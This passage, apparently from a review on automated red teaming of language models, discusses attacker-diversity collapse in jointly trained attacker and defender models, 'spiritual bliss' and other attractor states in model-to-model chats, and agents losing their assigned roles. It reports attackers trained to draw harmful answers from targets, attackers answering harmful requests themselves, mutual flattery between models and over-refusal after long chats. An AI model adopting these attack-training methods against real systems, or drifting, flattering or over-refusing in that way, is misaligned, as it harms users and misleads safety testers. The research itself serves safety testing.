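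The final convergence is better supported than the six-iteration delay. Each condition had only one run, and the runs with the changing and fixed defenders already differed at iteration 2, before the first defender update could have had an effect. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes three earlier runs with a changing defender, in which diversity first fell below 0.75 after 12, 10 and 11 updates, hardly later than in the fixed-defender run. Diversity at iteration 12 was higher in those three runs (0.70 to 0.76) than in the fixed-defender run (0.496), so a changing defender may still slow the decline. The three runs ended between 0.61 and 0.63.

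### Why the studies disagree

Length of training could explain the disagreement. If Tava had stopped at iteration 12, the result would have matched that of Liu and colleagues, with a collapsed attacker against the fixed defender and a varied one against the changing defender. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 steps, when diversity was still high and level. That doesn't rule out a later fall, since from iteration 3 to iteration 9 Tava's jointly trained attacker was more varied than at the start, and it declined only after that.

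The 200 steps in Liu and colleagues' study cannot be converted into a number of Tava's iterations, because Liu and colleagues adjusted all of the model's weights in very small steps, while Tava trained a small set of added weights with up to 64 larger steps per iteration. A longer run of Self-RedTeam would be the obvious test.

The choice of measure explains less of the difference between the two results. Liu and colleagues' tactic count pools attacks on many requests, whereas Tava's main measure compares attacks on the same request. An attacker with one favourite attack for each request could look varied in one study and collapsed in the other. But Tava also compared attacks on different requests, and the distance between them fell by 41% with the changing defender and 47% with the fixed one. Automatic labels put 57% to 62% of the jointly trained attacker's late output in a single family,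 up from 5%, so a tactic count would probably have shown collapse too.

Some measures would not have detected this. Tava counted how many three-word sequences the attacks on one request had in common, and the score barely changed during training in any of the runs, because the attacks had nearly the same meaning but different wording.

The defender's strength may matter as much as the length of training. In Self-RedTeam, the defender eventually gave safe answers almost every time, and the attacker's success fell. Tava's defender learned much less. Late in training, 57% to 65% of attacks still got past the updated defender, compared with 51% to 67% for one that was never updated. Attacks that resembled earlier successes also kept their advantage after each defender update. If the favourite attack keeps working, training does not push the attacker to find another. Tava acknowledges that each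 defender update lasted only about 12 steps and that more training might change the result.

These differences are confounded with several others, including Self-RedTeam's private reasoning, its harmless requests and its use of one model for both roles. The two studies are compatible if a defender has to improve quickly enough to make old attacks useless, but no experiment has yet varied how quickly the defender learns while holding everything else constant.

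### Attempts to keep the attacks varied

Tava's experiments grew out of a finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues that the attacker tends to settle on a narrow set of approaches. Their method, AdvGRPO, also trains an attacker and a defender in alternation, but they measured diversity only in attackers trained alone against GPT-4.1, whose weights stayed fixed. They compare several trained attackers with each other but give no diversity score for an untrained attacker or a jointly trained one, so their evidence about joint training is weaker than Tava's.

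Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two ways to keep the attacks varied. The first was a bonus for keeping the attacker's choice of words unpredictable. It raised the average distance between attacks on the same request from 0.30 to 0.34, but the attacks' success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. When the researchers read the attacks, they found the same few ideas with new surface details. A stronger bonus made the text incoherent. The second method balanced the training updates to keep the unpredictability of word choice roughly constant, and it left the distance at 0.30. They concluded that a reward for variety has to compare strategies, because an attacker can change its words without changing its approach.

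Rewarding variety more directly is possible but unreliable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B with a penalty for similar attacks. When another copy of the same model served as target and judge, the attacks became more varied and worked better on unfamiliar requests, but slightly worse on familiar ones. When a different model served as target and judge, the researchers used the settings that had worked best without the penalty, but training collapsed and the attacker almost stopped succeeding, for reasons they couldn't explain.

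*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes preliminary experiments at OpenAI in which an attacker trained jointly with a single defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, but it gives no figure for how often. Training against many defenders, especially ones with different strengths, encouraged the attacker to look for weaknesses specific to each one. In one demonstration, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders. The attacks the attacker found for one defender often failed against the other eight.

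This shows that the attacker adapted to its opponent, but not that it varied its attacks against any one defender, since an attacker with exactly one trick per defender would produce the same result. Still, because all nine defenders were fixed, the demonstration suggests that a mix of opponents can broaden an attacker's repertoire even when none of them is learning. For a developer who wants to test only one model, the extra defenders would be useful for training the attacker before the test.

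### When new attacks may just be odd English

Liu and colleagues also argue that joint training discovers attacks that the original model wouldn't have thought of. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

Here N is the number of words or word pieces, and p is the probability the model assigned to each one given those before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Liu and colleagues report that the original model's perplexity on the jointly trained attacker's messages rose from 8.62 to 24.74, and they interpret the rise as novelty.

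The main text of their paper attributes the lower figure, 8.62, to the attacker trained alone, but the detailed results attribute it to the untrained model. If the detailed results are right, the comparison shows that training changed the attacks, but not that joint training changed them more than training the attacker alone would have.

Lee and colleagues used nearly the same measure for the opposite purpose, to keep their translation agent's English from drifting. A new idea raises perplexity, but so do clumsy phrasing and broken grammar. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues' strongest bonus for unpredictable wording produced nonsense and no new strategies.

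The perplexity of Liu and colleagues' attacker nearly tripled, but its diversity rose by only 3.7% over the untrained model. A second jointly trained attacker had a lower perplexity, 20.00, but slightly higher diversity. The large rise in perplexity therefore doesn't reflect a similar rise in variety. It could come from a new style that the attacker uses everywhere or from worse English, and these numbers don't show which.

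Some of their published samples give reason to check. One trained attacker had to rework a plain question about what led to the rise of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Its version asked which "cryptic prophecy" had triggered the civil war. The sentence is fluent, but the attacker made up the prophecy, which is close to what Lazaridou and colleagues call semantic drift. Another attacker, reasoning privately about the same question, made a garbled remark about "big brotherhood" taking part in an election and then declined the task. These are two hand-picked examples from a related model, so they can't show how common the problem is.

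A better check would be to have people rate the fluency of attacks from before and after training without knowing which were which. A rise in perplexity with no loss of fluency or meaning would support Liu and colleagues' interpretation. The result wouldn't affect their evidence that joint training spread attacks over more tactics, because their tactic counts don't rely on perplexity.

### Single messages and longer conversations

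In Self-RedTeam's training and in all of Tava's experiments, the attacker sends one message and the defender gives one answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues' joint training was also single-turn. They also trained attackers alone, in conversations of up to three turns, but they measured diversity on single messages. GPT-Red's training was mostly single-turn but included some multi-turn conversations, and Wallace and colleagues don't report diversity separately for the two.

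Collapse in these studies therefore means that an attacker starts different tests in much the same way. This does not establish whether it also repeats itself within a conversation. An attacker that always opens the same way might still adapt to the replies, or it might have no other attack to try. A single exchange also cannot show two models drifting into small talk or adopting each other's tone.

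The narrowing matters for long tests. Because it is in the attacker's weights, a hundred conversations with a collapsed attacker may mostly measure the target's resistance to one approach.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that in longer conversations, their attackers sometimes began answering the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the defender to answer it. An attacker that does this is behaving like the assistant it is supposed to be testing. They call this a common failure in multi-turn training, and gave such messages no reward for prompt quality when they could detect them from features such as numbered lists or code. They don't say how often it happened, or whether the same models would do it in a long conversation without any training.

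## Experiments on where conversations between two language models settle

Conversations between two models can degenerate even when the models' weights are fixed. Developers and researchers have left pairs of models talking for dozens of turns, and many of the conversations ended in a few recognisable ways, such as mutual thanks, a repeated phrase or rows of emoji. Researchers call such an ending an attractor, meaning a pattern that a model's conversations repeatedly settle into, whatever their topic. The term comes from mathematics, where an attractor is a state that a system approaches from many different starting points.

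### Two copies of Claude Opus 4 with nothing to do

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes the best-known case. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and their messages became more spiritual and poetic. By the 30th turn, most conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and they often included Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages that stood for silence.

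Anthropic counted the words and emoji in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. The word "consciousness" appeared in all of them, an average of about 96 times per conversation. A spiral emoji appeared in 16.5% of them, but in one conversation the models used it 2,725 times. Anthropic called this ending the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it emerged without intentional training.

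In another version of the experiment, the models could end the conversation at any time, and they usually did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual language, the emoji and the silence. Most of the strange material therefore comes from turns after the point where the models usually end the conversation if they can. The same may apply to red-teaming runs with a fixed number of turns, because the target has to keep replying even when it has nothing left to add.

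### Other models and other endings

Anthropic later ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several Claude models, using variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the endings changed from one generation to the next:

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
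| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single emoji sent back and forth | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single emoji sent back and forth | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

The topics also changed, with consciousness the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised to let the next symbol be the last word, the other thanked it, and they kept exchanging emoji and farewells. In some conversations, the models made up a small task at the start but dropped it within a few turns.

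Models from other companies can also reach the bliss state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tested seven models, running five conversations between two copies of each, with 60 messages (30 turns) per conversation. A judge model assigned each transcript to one of six phases, the last two being "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression". Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached these last two phases before the conversation was half over and stayed there. GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 mostly did not. The researchers also surveyed two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but ran no conversations with them.

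The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's statement that the bliss state disappeared entirely from the 4.5 generation onwards. The two groups were probably counting different things. Anthropic described the state as long runs of capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. In the sample that Lopez-Sola and colleagues published, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with short phrases about gratitude and peaceful silence, which fit their last phase but not Anthropic's description. Ko and Geiping published a debate between Claude Opus 4.5 and itself that ended similarly, with phrases such as "Stillness shared" and "Here." Later Claude models may have stopped using the emoji while still trailing off into short phrases. The prompts also differed. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told the models to explore whatever "calls to you", which may have encouraged a contemplative tone.

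A model that avoids the bliss state can still get stuck. In one of Grok 4.3's conversations, the two copies kept discussing an invented lawsuit about floods, and late messages kept opening with "Let's stay inside the flood docket". The judge assigned this conversation to the first phase because the six phases describe progress towards bliss and don't cover loops about anything else. A reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tried the same thing with GPT-4o and got more and more advice on "stakeholder engagement".

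Such endings don't necessarily show what a model prefers to talk about, because each message can be a plausible reply to the one before it even if nothing in the model favours where the conversation ends up. Another reader of the post compared these endings to finishing a bowl of potato chips one at a time despite being full.

Simpler experiments have also produced repetition. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) describes conversations in which two models received a starting sentence and no instructions, then responded to each other. Many of the conversations became repetitive and stayed that way. The replies were at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and often broke off mid-sentence, so conversations with longer replies might develop differently. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes a similar narrowing among three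 model instances that had no topic, roles or rewards.

In red teaming, the attacker and the target are usually different models, and mixing models may reduce the repetition. One LessWrong reader compressed the post's transcript files, since repetitive text compresses more. The files from conversations between different models shrank to between a quarter and a third of their original size, while nearly all the same-model files shrank to about a ninth or less, and one to a fifty-seventh. But longer files also tend to compress more, and the reader didn't say whether the files were similar in length.

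### Measuring how far two models move towards each other

Ko and Geiping studied mixed pairs more carefully, using debates in which one model supported a proposal and the other opposed it for 20 turns. The 20 topics included school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty. In the prompts, they told each model that it "intrinsically" believed its side and asked it for thoughtful contributions to an online forum. The main comparison covered seven models, mostly small, inexpensive ones such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each debated a copy of itself and one or more of the others.

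As Tava did with attacks, Ko and Geiping converted every reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its content. From each embedding they subtracted the average for its topic, so that a reply about zoos could be compared with one about the death penalty. They treated each model's last reply as its endpoint. They used the endpoint of a same-model debate as the reference, because it shows where a model ends up without influence from a different one.

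Call model A's endpoint s_A when it debates itself and m_A when it debates model B, and likewise for B. Pair contraction measures how much closer together the two models end up than their same-model endpoints were:

contraction = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|

Partnerward pull measures how far a model has moved along the straight line from its own reference point to its partner's:

pull on A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

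A pull of 0 means that A hasn't moved along that line at all, and a pull of 1 means that it has gone the whole way. Dominance compares the two models:

dominance of A over B = pull on B − pull on A

A small example uses two numbers instead of 384. Suppose A ends at (0, 0) and B at (10, 0) when each debates itself, so they are 10 apart. When they debate each other, A ends at (2, 3) and B at (5, −1), which are 5 apart. The contraction is 1 − 5/10, or 50%. A has moved 2 of the 10 units towards B, a pull of 0.2, and B has moved 5 units towards A, a pull of 0.5. A's dominance over B is the difference, 0.3.

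Both models also moved off the line between the reference points. If A had ended at (2, 5) and B at (5, −4), both pulls would be unchanged, but the models would be about 9.5 apart and the contraction would be only 5%. One model can therefore pull another strongly without the two ending up close together.

### Which models moved

Averaged over 17 pairings, the contraction was 23.6%. Models usually ended closer together than their reference points, but most of the distance remained. The pairings differed widely:

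| Pair | Contraction | Model with the stronger pull | Its dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% | GPT-4o mini | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 52.7% | GPT-4o mini | 0.245 |
| Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku | 36.6% | Claude Haiku | 0.484 |
| Qwen 3.5 and Claude Haiku | 26.9% | Neither clearly | 0.042 |
| Nemotron and Claude Haiku | 4.0% | Claude Haiku | 0.538 |
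| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | −1.3% | Gemini Flash | 0.332 |

Claude Haiku moved least, with an average pull of 0.266, and it clearly dominated four of its five partners. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with a pull of 0.665. Ko and Geiping call it especially malleable, but GPT-4o mini was its only partner in these pairings, so it might move less with a different partner. The other models had pulls between 0.357 (Qwen 3.5) and 0.588 (Nemotron).

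Chance probably inflates all of these pulls. If a model's debate with itself happens to end somewhere unusual, its next debate on the topic will probably end somewhere more typical, whoever the partner is. The partner's reference point doesn't share that unusual result, so the return to a typical position tends to bring the model closer to the partner and is measured as pull. Ko and Geiping estimated that ordinary variation accounts for most of the sideways movement (0.752 of 0.817), but they made no such estimate for the pull. The finding that Claude Haiku resists its partners is more reliable than the high figures for other models, since on average this effect makes a model look easier to move than it is.

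The results also depend on the method of averaging. Ko and Geiping compared endpoints topic by topic and then averaged the results. Averaging each model's endpoints over all topics first would have given a mean contraction of 44.0% and changed the dominant model in seven of the 17 pairings. When they repeated the topic-by-topic analysis with a different embedding program, the overall pattern stayed the same.

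### How distinct the endpoints are

Ko and Geiping conclude that each model has its own attractor, a region where its debates with itself tend to end. Part of their evidence is a separation score:

separation = average squared distance between A's endpoints and the nearest other model's ÷ average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own centre

They interpret a score above 1 as a sign of separate regions, and all eight models they tested (the seven plus Claude Opus 4.5) scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the score can't fall below 1, because the numerator adds the spread of A's own endpoints to the distance. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2. Grok 4.1, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below 2, which means that the nearest other model's endpoints were on average closer to the centre of each model's region than its own endpoints were.

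Other checks support a weaker version of the claim. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the same-model debates, the models ended in similar places. Each model also ended in its own region when neither copy had a side to defend, so the assigned roles weren't the cause. A standard clustering measure, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.066 when the researchers grouped endpoints by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. The model predicts the ending a little better than the topic does, but the regions overlap heavily.

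The topic still mattered for most models. Over the course of a debate, replies on different topics became more alike for three of the eight models (Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5) and more varied for the other five. Those five may have attractors in the loose sense of a habitual manner, but their debates on different topics didn't converge on one ending.

### Flattery and talk about the conversation

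To see how the replies changed, Ko and Geiping had another model score them for traits such as agreement and flattery. Between the first few turns and the last few, average agreement rose from 0.279 to 0.688 on a scale from −1 to 1, and direct rebuttals fell from 15.7% of the argument to 6.1%. The share of social filler with no argument in it rose from 1.5% to 51% in GPT-4o mini's messages and from 3.3% to 11% in Grok 4.1's.

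Models also picked up habits from their partners. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and such comments made up a larger share of its partners' messages, by about 15 percentage points, than when those partners debated themselves. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Claude Haiku asked whether the two models had tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation too, and both models stopped arguing about phones.

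Flattery spread in the same way. Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini raised their partners' flattery scores by 0.116, 0.097 and 0.080 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite thanked GPT-4o mini for a thoughtful point, GPT-4o mini returned the compliment, and by the later turns they were mostly calling each other inspiring. Partners of Claude Haiku and Grok 4.1 flattered slightly less than when talking to themselves.

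### Similar style without agreement

Two models can come to sound more alike without agreeing more. After every turn, Ko and Geiping showed each model the whole conversation so far and asked it to rate six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral, whichever side they had started on. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it.

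Grok 4.1 kept its strongly supportive stance throughout. Its pull was 0.517, near the middle of the range, so its replies moved towards its partners' replies about as far as other models' did. Ko and Geiping note that with Grok, the supporters' and opposers' replies became similar while their stated positions stayed apart. An embedding captures tone, format and vocabulary as well as opinion, and a model can change the other three without changing its opinion.

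Repeated wording is also different from repeated meaning. For GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the overlap in wording between consecutive turns rose to between 0.67 and 0.85, where 1 means identical text. For Grok and Claude, it reached only about 0.2. Similarity in meaning didn't rise with the overlap in wording, and in several cases it fell. Tava's trained attackers instead wrote attacks that differed in wording but had nearly the same meaning. A tester who checks for only one kind of repetition could miss the other.

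In red teaming, a drop in hostility is therefore poor evidence that the attacker has given up. An attacker could copy the target's polite tone and still be pressing for a brand of frying pan. To find out whether a turn is on-task, someone has to check what the attacker is asking for.

### When one side has an adversarial objective

None of these models was trying to make its partner misbehave. Anthropic describes a "lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective" in its free conversations, but a red-teaming attacker has an objective. The share of free conversations that end in emoji is therefore not an estimate of how many red-teaming conversations will end that way.

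Ko and Geiping's debates are closer to red teaming because the two sides started out opposed. Most of the debates still grew friendlier, but the prompts didn't tell the models to win. A debater that concedes a good point is following its prompt, while an attacker that comes to agree with the target's rules has failed. The debaters also had equivalent instructions, whereas in red teaming only the attacker is told that the conversation is a test.

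Models can still drift when they have an objective. Anthropic saw Claude Opus 4 enter the bliss state in about 13% of its automated audits. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) found that models with assigned roles, mostly in business conversations, sometimes abandoned them for their partner's. The free conversations mainly show what kind of drift to look for in a given model. A tester could let a prospective attacker talk to a copy of itself for 30 turns, which takes little compute, and then watch for the same habits in the real test. Ko and Geiping's results also suggest trying each attacker with the intended target, since whether a model gives way can depend on its partner. None of these studies measured how much protection an objective gives, which would require running the same pairs of models with and without one.

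A long friendly conversation may also change how the target handles a later harmful request. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed each finished conversation in a model's context and then gave the model harmful requests. All five models that had room to improve gave safe answers more often than they did without the conversation. The gains were large for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and marginal for GPT-4.1 nano. They were larger after conversations that had reached the bliss state, but most of those conversations came from the three models with the largest gains, so the difference may be due to the models rather than the bliss state. A conversation about arithmetic also made harmful answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash less common, so the effect doesn't require spiritual content.

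Lopez-Sola and colleagues caution that open-ended talk may work differently from adversarial pressure, which can weaken a model's safeguards over a long conversation. But if an attacker drifts into small talk for 20 turns and then resumes its attack, that could make the target look safer than it would in a fresh conversation. It could also make the target less useful, since Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests after talking to itself.

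## Experiments on models losing their assigned role

Buyers and sellers lose something by giving way, unlike the debaters in Ko and Geiping's experiments, so a purchase is a harder test of whether a model can stay on its own side. Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce had pairs of models negotiate purchases and looked for echoing, in which an agent abandons its assigned role and takes on its partner's.

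### Customers who spoke for the hotel

In the hotel version, one model booked a room on a customer's behalf and the other represented the hotel. Each had its own tools and a private scoring rule. The customer's model had a budget of $150 a night. It gained a point for every dollar below that, lost a point for every dollar above, and gained a few more for a better bed or breakfast. The hotel's model gained a tenth of a point per dollar of profit and a point for each extra it sold. The two competed over price, but a cheap enough breakfast could earn points for both.

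One customer accepted a room for $140 and gave its name, and the hotel confirmed the booking. The customer then confirmed the same booking back to the hotel and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In the supply-chain version, a buyer asked about lithium-ion cells, which the supplier couldn't find in its catalogue. The buyer then wrote a formal offer to sell 100,000 of them, with a price and a delivery date.

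The researchers paired each of 22 customers, which were models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta at various reasoning settings, with each of three sellers. The 66 pairings produced over 2,500 conversations about hotel rooms, cars, industrial supplies and, for comparison, medical check-ups. A conversation ended when the agents finished the task or had each replied 12 times.

GPT-4o then read each successfully completed conversation and decided whether an agent had taken on the other's role, which agent it was and where it started. Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with 91.1% of the verdicts. (Shekkizhar and colleagues give the size of the sample as 150 conversations, although the detailed percentages only fit 90.)

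Three other models judged a second sample and found echoing in 38% to 46% of conversations, compared with GPT-4o's 28%. The researchers take this as a sign that their published rates may be too low, but the other judges probably overcounted. Human reviewers rejected about 13% of GPT-4o's positive verdicts and about 4% of its negative ones, and at an overall rate of 28% those errors roughly cancel out.

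### Rates from 5% to 70%

How often echoing happened depended heavily on the customer model and sometimes on what it was buying:

| Customer model | Share of purchase conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% to 73%, depending on the purchase |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% overall |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% overall |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% to 13%, depending on the purchase |
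| GPT-5 | 2% to 10%, depending on the purchase |

The two Llama models echoed less often than many larger ones, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. A model with a low rate in one setting can also have a high rate in another. In the medical check-ups, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, 30%, while most models showed no echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the clear difference in authority between doctor and patient helps most models keep their roles apart.

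Giving the models more time to reason made little difference. The rate was 37.7% without reasoning and 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. This may be because the models rarely checked in their written reasoning whether a message suited their assigned role. In one case, after the hotel had made the booking, a model playing the customer noted that the offer was "safely tucked away in my system now".

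A count of completed tasks would have missed this echoing, because the judge looked for it only in the 93.2% of conversations that ended successfully. An agent that loses its role can still do well in the negotiation. In one car sale, the dealer asked for $35,500, plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer replied as if it worked at the dealership, offering to include the camera and hold the price at $35,000. The dealer accepted, so the customer's confusion about its role saved it $1,000.

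Echoing first appeared at turn 7.6 on average. The study counts each agent's reply as a turn, so turn 8 is in the fourth exchange if the researchers numbered both agents' replies together, and in the eighth if they numbered each agent's separately. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 seldom echoed, but when they did, they started earlier, at around turn 3 or 4.

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the risk grows as a conversation gets longer, perhaps because the original instructions influence the model less. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so the typical slip came near the end, when the agents were settling the deal. Closing a sale involves confirmations and thanks, which are stock phrases for a seller. A customer might copy them at that stage regardless of the conversation's length. An experiment would have to vary the length of the negotiation before the deal to distinguish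 the two explanations.

### Why an attacker resembles a customer

Customers echoed more than sellers in all three kinds of purchase. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers tested 22 customers but only three sellers, which they chose partly for their low echoing rates. Still, GPT-4o, one of those three sellers, had an echoing rate of 58% as a car buyer.

The researchers attribute this to developers training the models to serve people. A hotel agent answers questions and makes bookings, much like an assistant, but a customer has to want something, judge offers and sometimes say no. Like the customer, an attacker in a red-teaming run plays the user, and it has to keep asking for something the target tends to refuse.

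Sometimes the attacker is also a simulated user. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, uses a simulated patient as the attacker. In one mode the patient becomes more distressed on a fixed schedule, and in the other it targets whatever weakness the chatbot has just shown. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the usual way to create such a user is to tell an ordinary assistant model to role-play a person.

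*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that assistant models are poor at staying in the role of a user, even in very short conversations. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, then tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time, compared with about 20% for GPT-4o mini and 22% and 37% for two small Llama models. The test is a little artificial, since a person setting a quiz might well know the answer. But it shows that a model can go back to answering questions by its second message, long before its instructions could get lost in a long transcript.

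Another of their tests is closer to red teaming. The assistant admitted that it couldn't answer a question and suggested a different subject. The four assistant models playing the user stuck to the original question between 55% and 89% of the time. The attacker in the cooking example lost its objective in much the same way. Naous and colleagues write that a user "must maintain a certain stubbornness", while a good assistant goes along with the other party.

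They also argue that better assistants make worse simulated users. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini on both of these tests, but the larger Llama model stuck to its question better than the smaller one. With only two pairs of models, all from 2024, these results support little more than a warning against assuming that the strongest available model will make the best attacker.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the same bias inside a model. They had Qwen 3.5 9B describe real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's, and recorded the numbers inside the network as it began each description. The average difference gives a direction that they call the user role vector:

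v = average of (h_user − h_assistant)

Here h_user and h_assistant are the lists of numbers for the two descriptions of the same conversation. The vector is modestly opposed to most of the assistant-like traits tested, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative. Simulated users whose internal state lay further along the vector tended to resemble real users more closely (correlation of 0.43).

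In 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, the simulated user moved back along this vector as the conversation went on. The assistant's messages came from recorded conversations, so they didn't depend on what the simulated user wrote. The user role therefore faded without feedback between two models.

The customers in the echoing study had a mutually acceptable deal to aim for, so cooperation was part of their job. An attacker has no such deal, which might make it easier to stay opposed to the target. But an attacker's objective also conflicts with its safety training, which gives it another reason to abandon that objective. None of these studies tested which effect is stronger.

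The limited direct evidence fits the comparison. In trial runs of more than about 15 turns, Owiredu-Ashley's attacker adopted the target's helpful tone and ended up thanking it for its insights. Like a buyer writing a sales offer, Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers sometimes began answering the harmful request themselves.

Echoing rates don't directly measure the share of wasted turns, because an attacker that has started to write like an assistant may still be pursuing its objective.

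### Stronger prompts and role labels

Shekkizhar and colleagues first tried the easiest remedy, a better role prompt. The minimal version stated only that the model was a customer agent. A fuller version described what a customer is trying to do. The strongest added that the agent represented the customer's interests alone and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue. The additions helped some models a little, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64% and 73% with every version.

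A fixed format for replies worked better. Each reply began with a short statement of the agent's own role, followed by the message, and the software passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to 9%, though each reply was a few words longer.

The 9% figure comes from 24 combinations using GPT and Claude Sonnet models. It excludes the Gemini models, which failed when they had to use tools and this format together. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, so leaving it out accounts for part of the apparent fall from about a third. The format should be easy to add to most attackers, although stating "I am the user" doesn't ensure that the rest of the message pursues the objective.

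A third attempt to keep agents in their roles backfired. Every few turns, the software added a reminder of the role to the end of the agent's own last message in its history. One customer agent began ending its messages with the reminder, apparently copying the style of its earlier ones, but still confirmed bookings on the hotel's behalf.

### Telling each model which lines are its own

The testing software may cause some role loss. Chat models read a conversation as a series of messages labelled "user" or "assistant", and they are trained to write the assistant's messages. When two models share one labelled transcript, the labels can be right for only one of them. The other sees its own earlier messages labelled "user" and its partner's labelled "assistant", the role it was trained to continue.

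In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) propose a simple correction. Their system generates conversations between a responder and a client with an invented personality. It stores each message with the name of its speaker, then makes a separate copy of the transcript for each model. Each copy labels the receiving model's own messages "self" and the other model's messages "partner", but keeps the wording and order the same.

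Luo and Laban compared this method with an ordinary shared transcript, using three models in all nine pairings and conversations of up to 20 messages. In one shared-transcript conversation, a client who felt overwhelmed by financial planning asked for help. In its very next message it asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Human annotators found this kind of reversal in the following shares of conversations:

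| Client model | With GPT-4o mini as responder | With DeepSeek V3.2 | With Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With separate copies, the annotators found no cases of a model losing its assigned role in any of the nine pairings. The method needs no training and no extra model calls, so it adds almost no computation.

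There is some reason to doubt the zeros. A judge model flagged between 3% and 24% of the conversations made with separate copies, and the annotators rejected all of those verdicts. In the shared-transcript sample, they had confirmed 97% of the same judge's positive verdicts. It's odd for a judge's positive verdicts to go from nearly always right to always wrong. Luo and Laban hid the judge's verdicts from the annotators but don't mention hiding which method produced each conversation, and an annotator who knew the method might have been more lenient.

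Even if the zeros are right, correct labels probably won't remove echoing everywhere. The code that Shekkizhar and colleagues published for their failed reminder treats an agent's own past messages as the "assistant" ones, so their agents seem to have had correctly labelled histories, and many echoed anyway. Mislabelled transcripts are best seen as one avoidable cause of echoing, which testers should rule out before blaming the attacker model.

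Separate copies did less to keep the client's personality steady. At intervals, Luo and Laban asked the client about its values, its way of coping with stress and its motivation, without adding the questions to the conversation. They converted the answers into embeddings and compared them with answers from before the conversation:

drift = 1 − cos(answer at turn t, answer at the start)

Drift fell most in GPT-4o mini's descriptions of coping with stress, by three quarters of a standard deviation. DeepSeek's account of its motivation drifted about as much as before. A model can evidently stay in the role of client and still drift from the personality it was assigned.

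### When to remind a model, and of what

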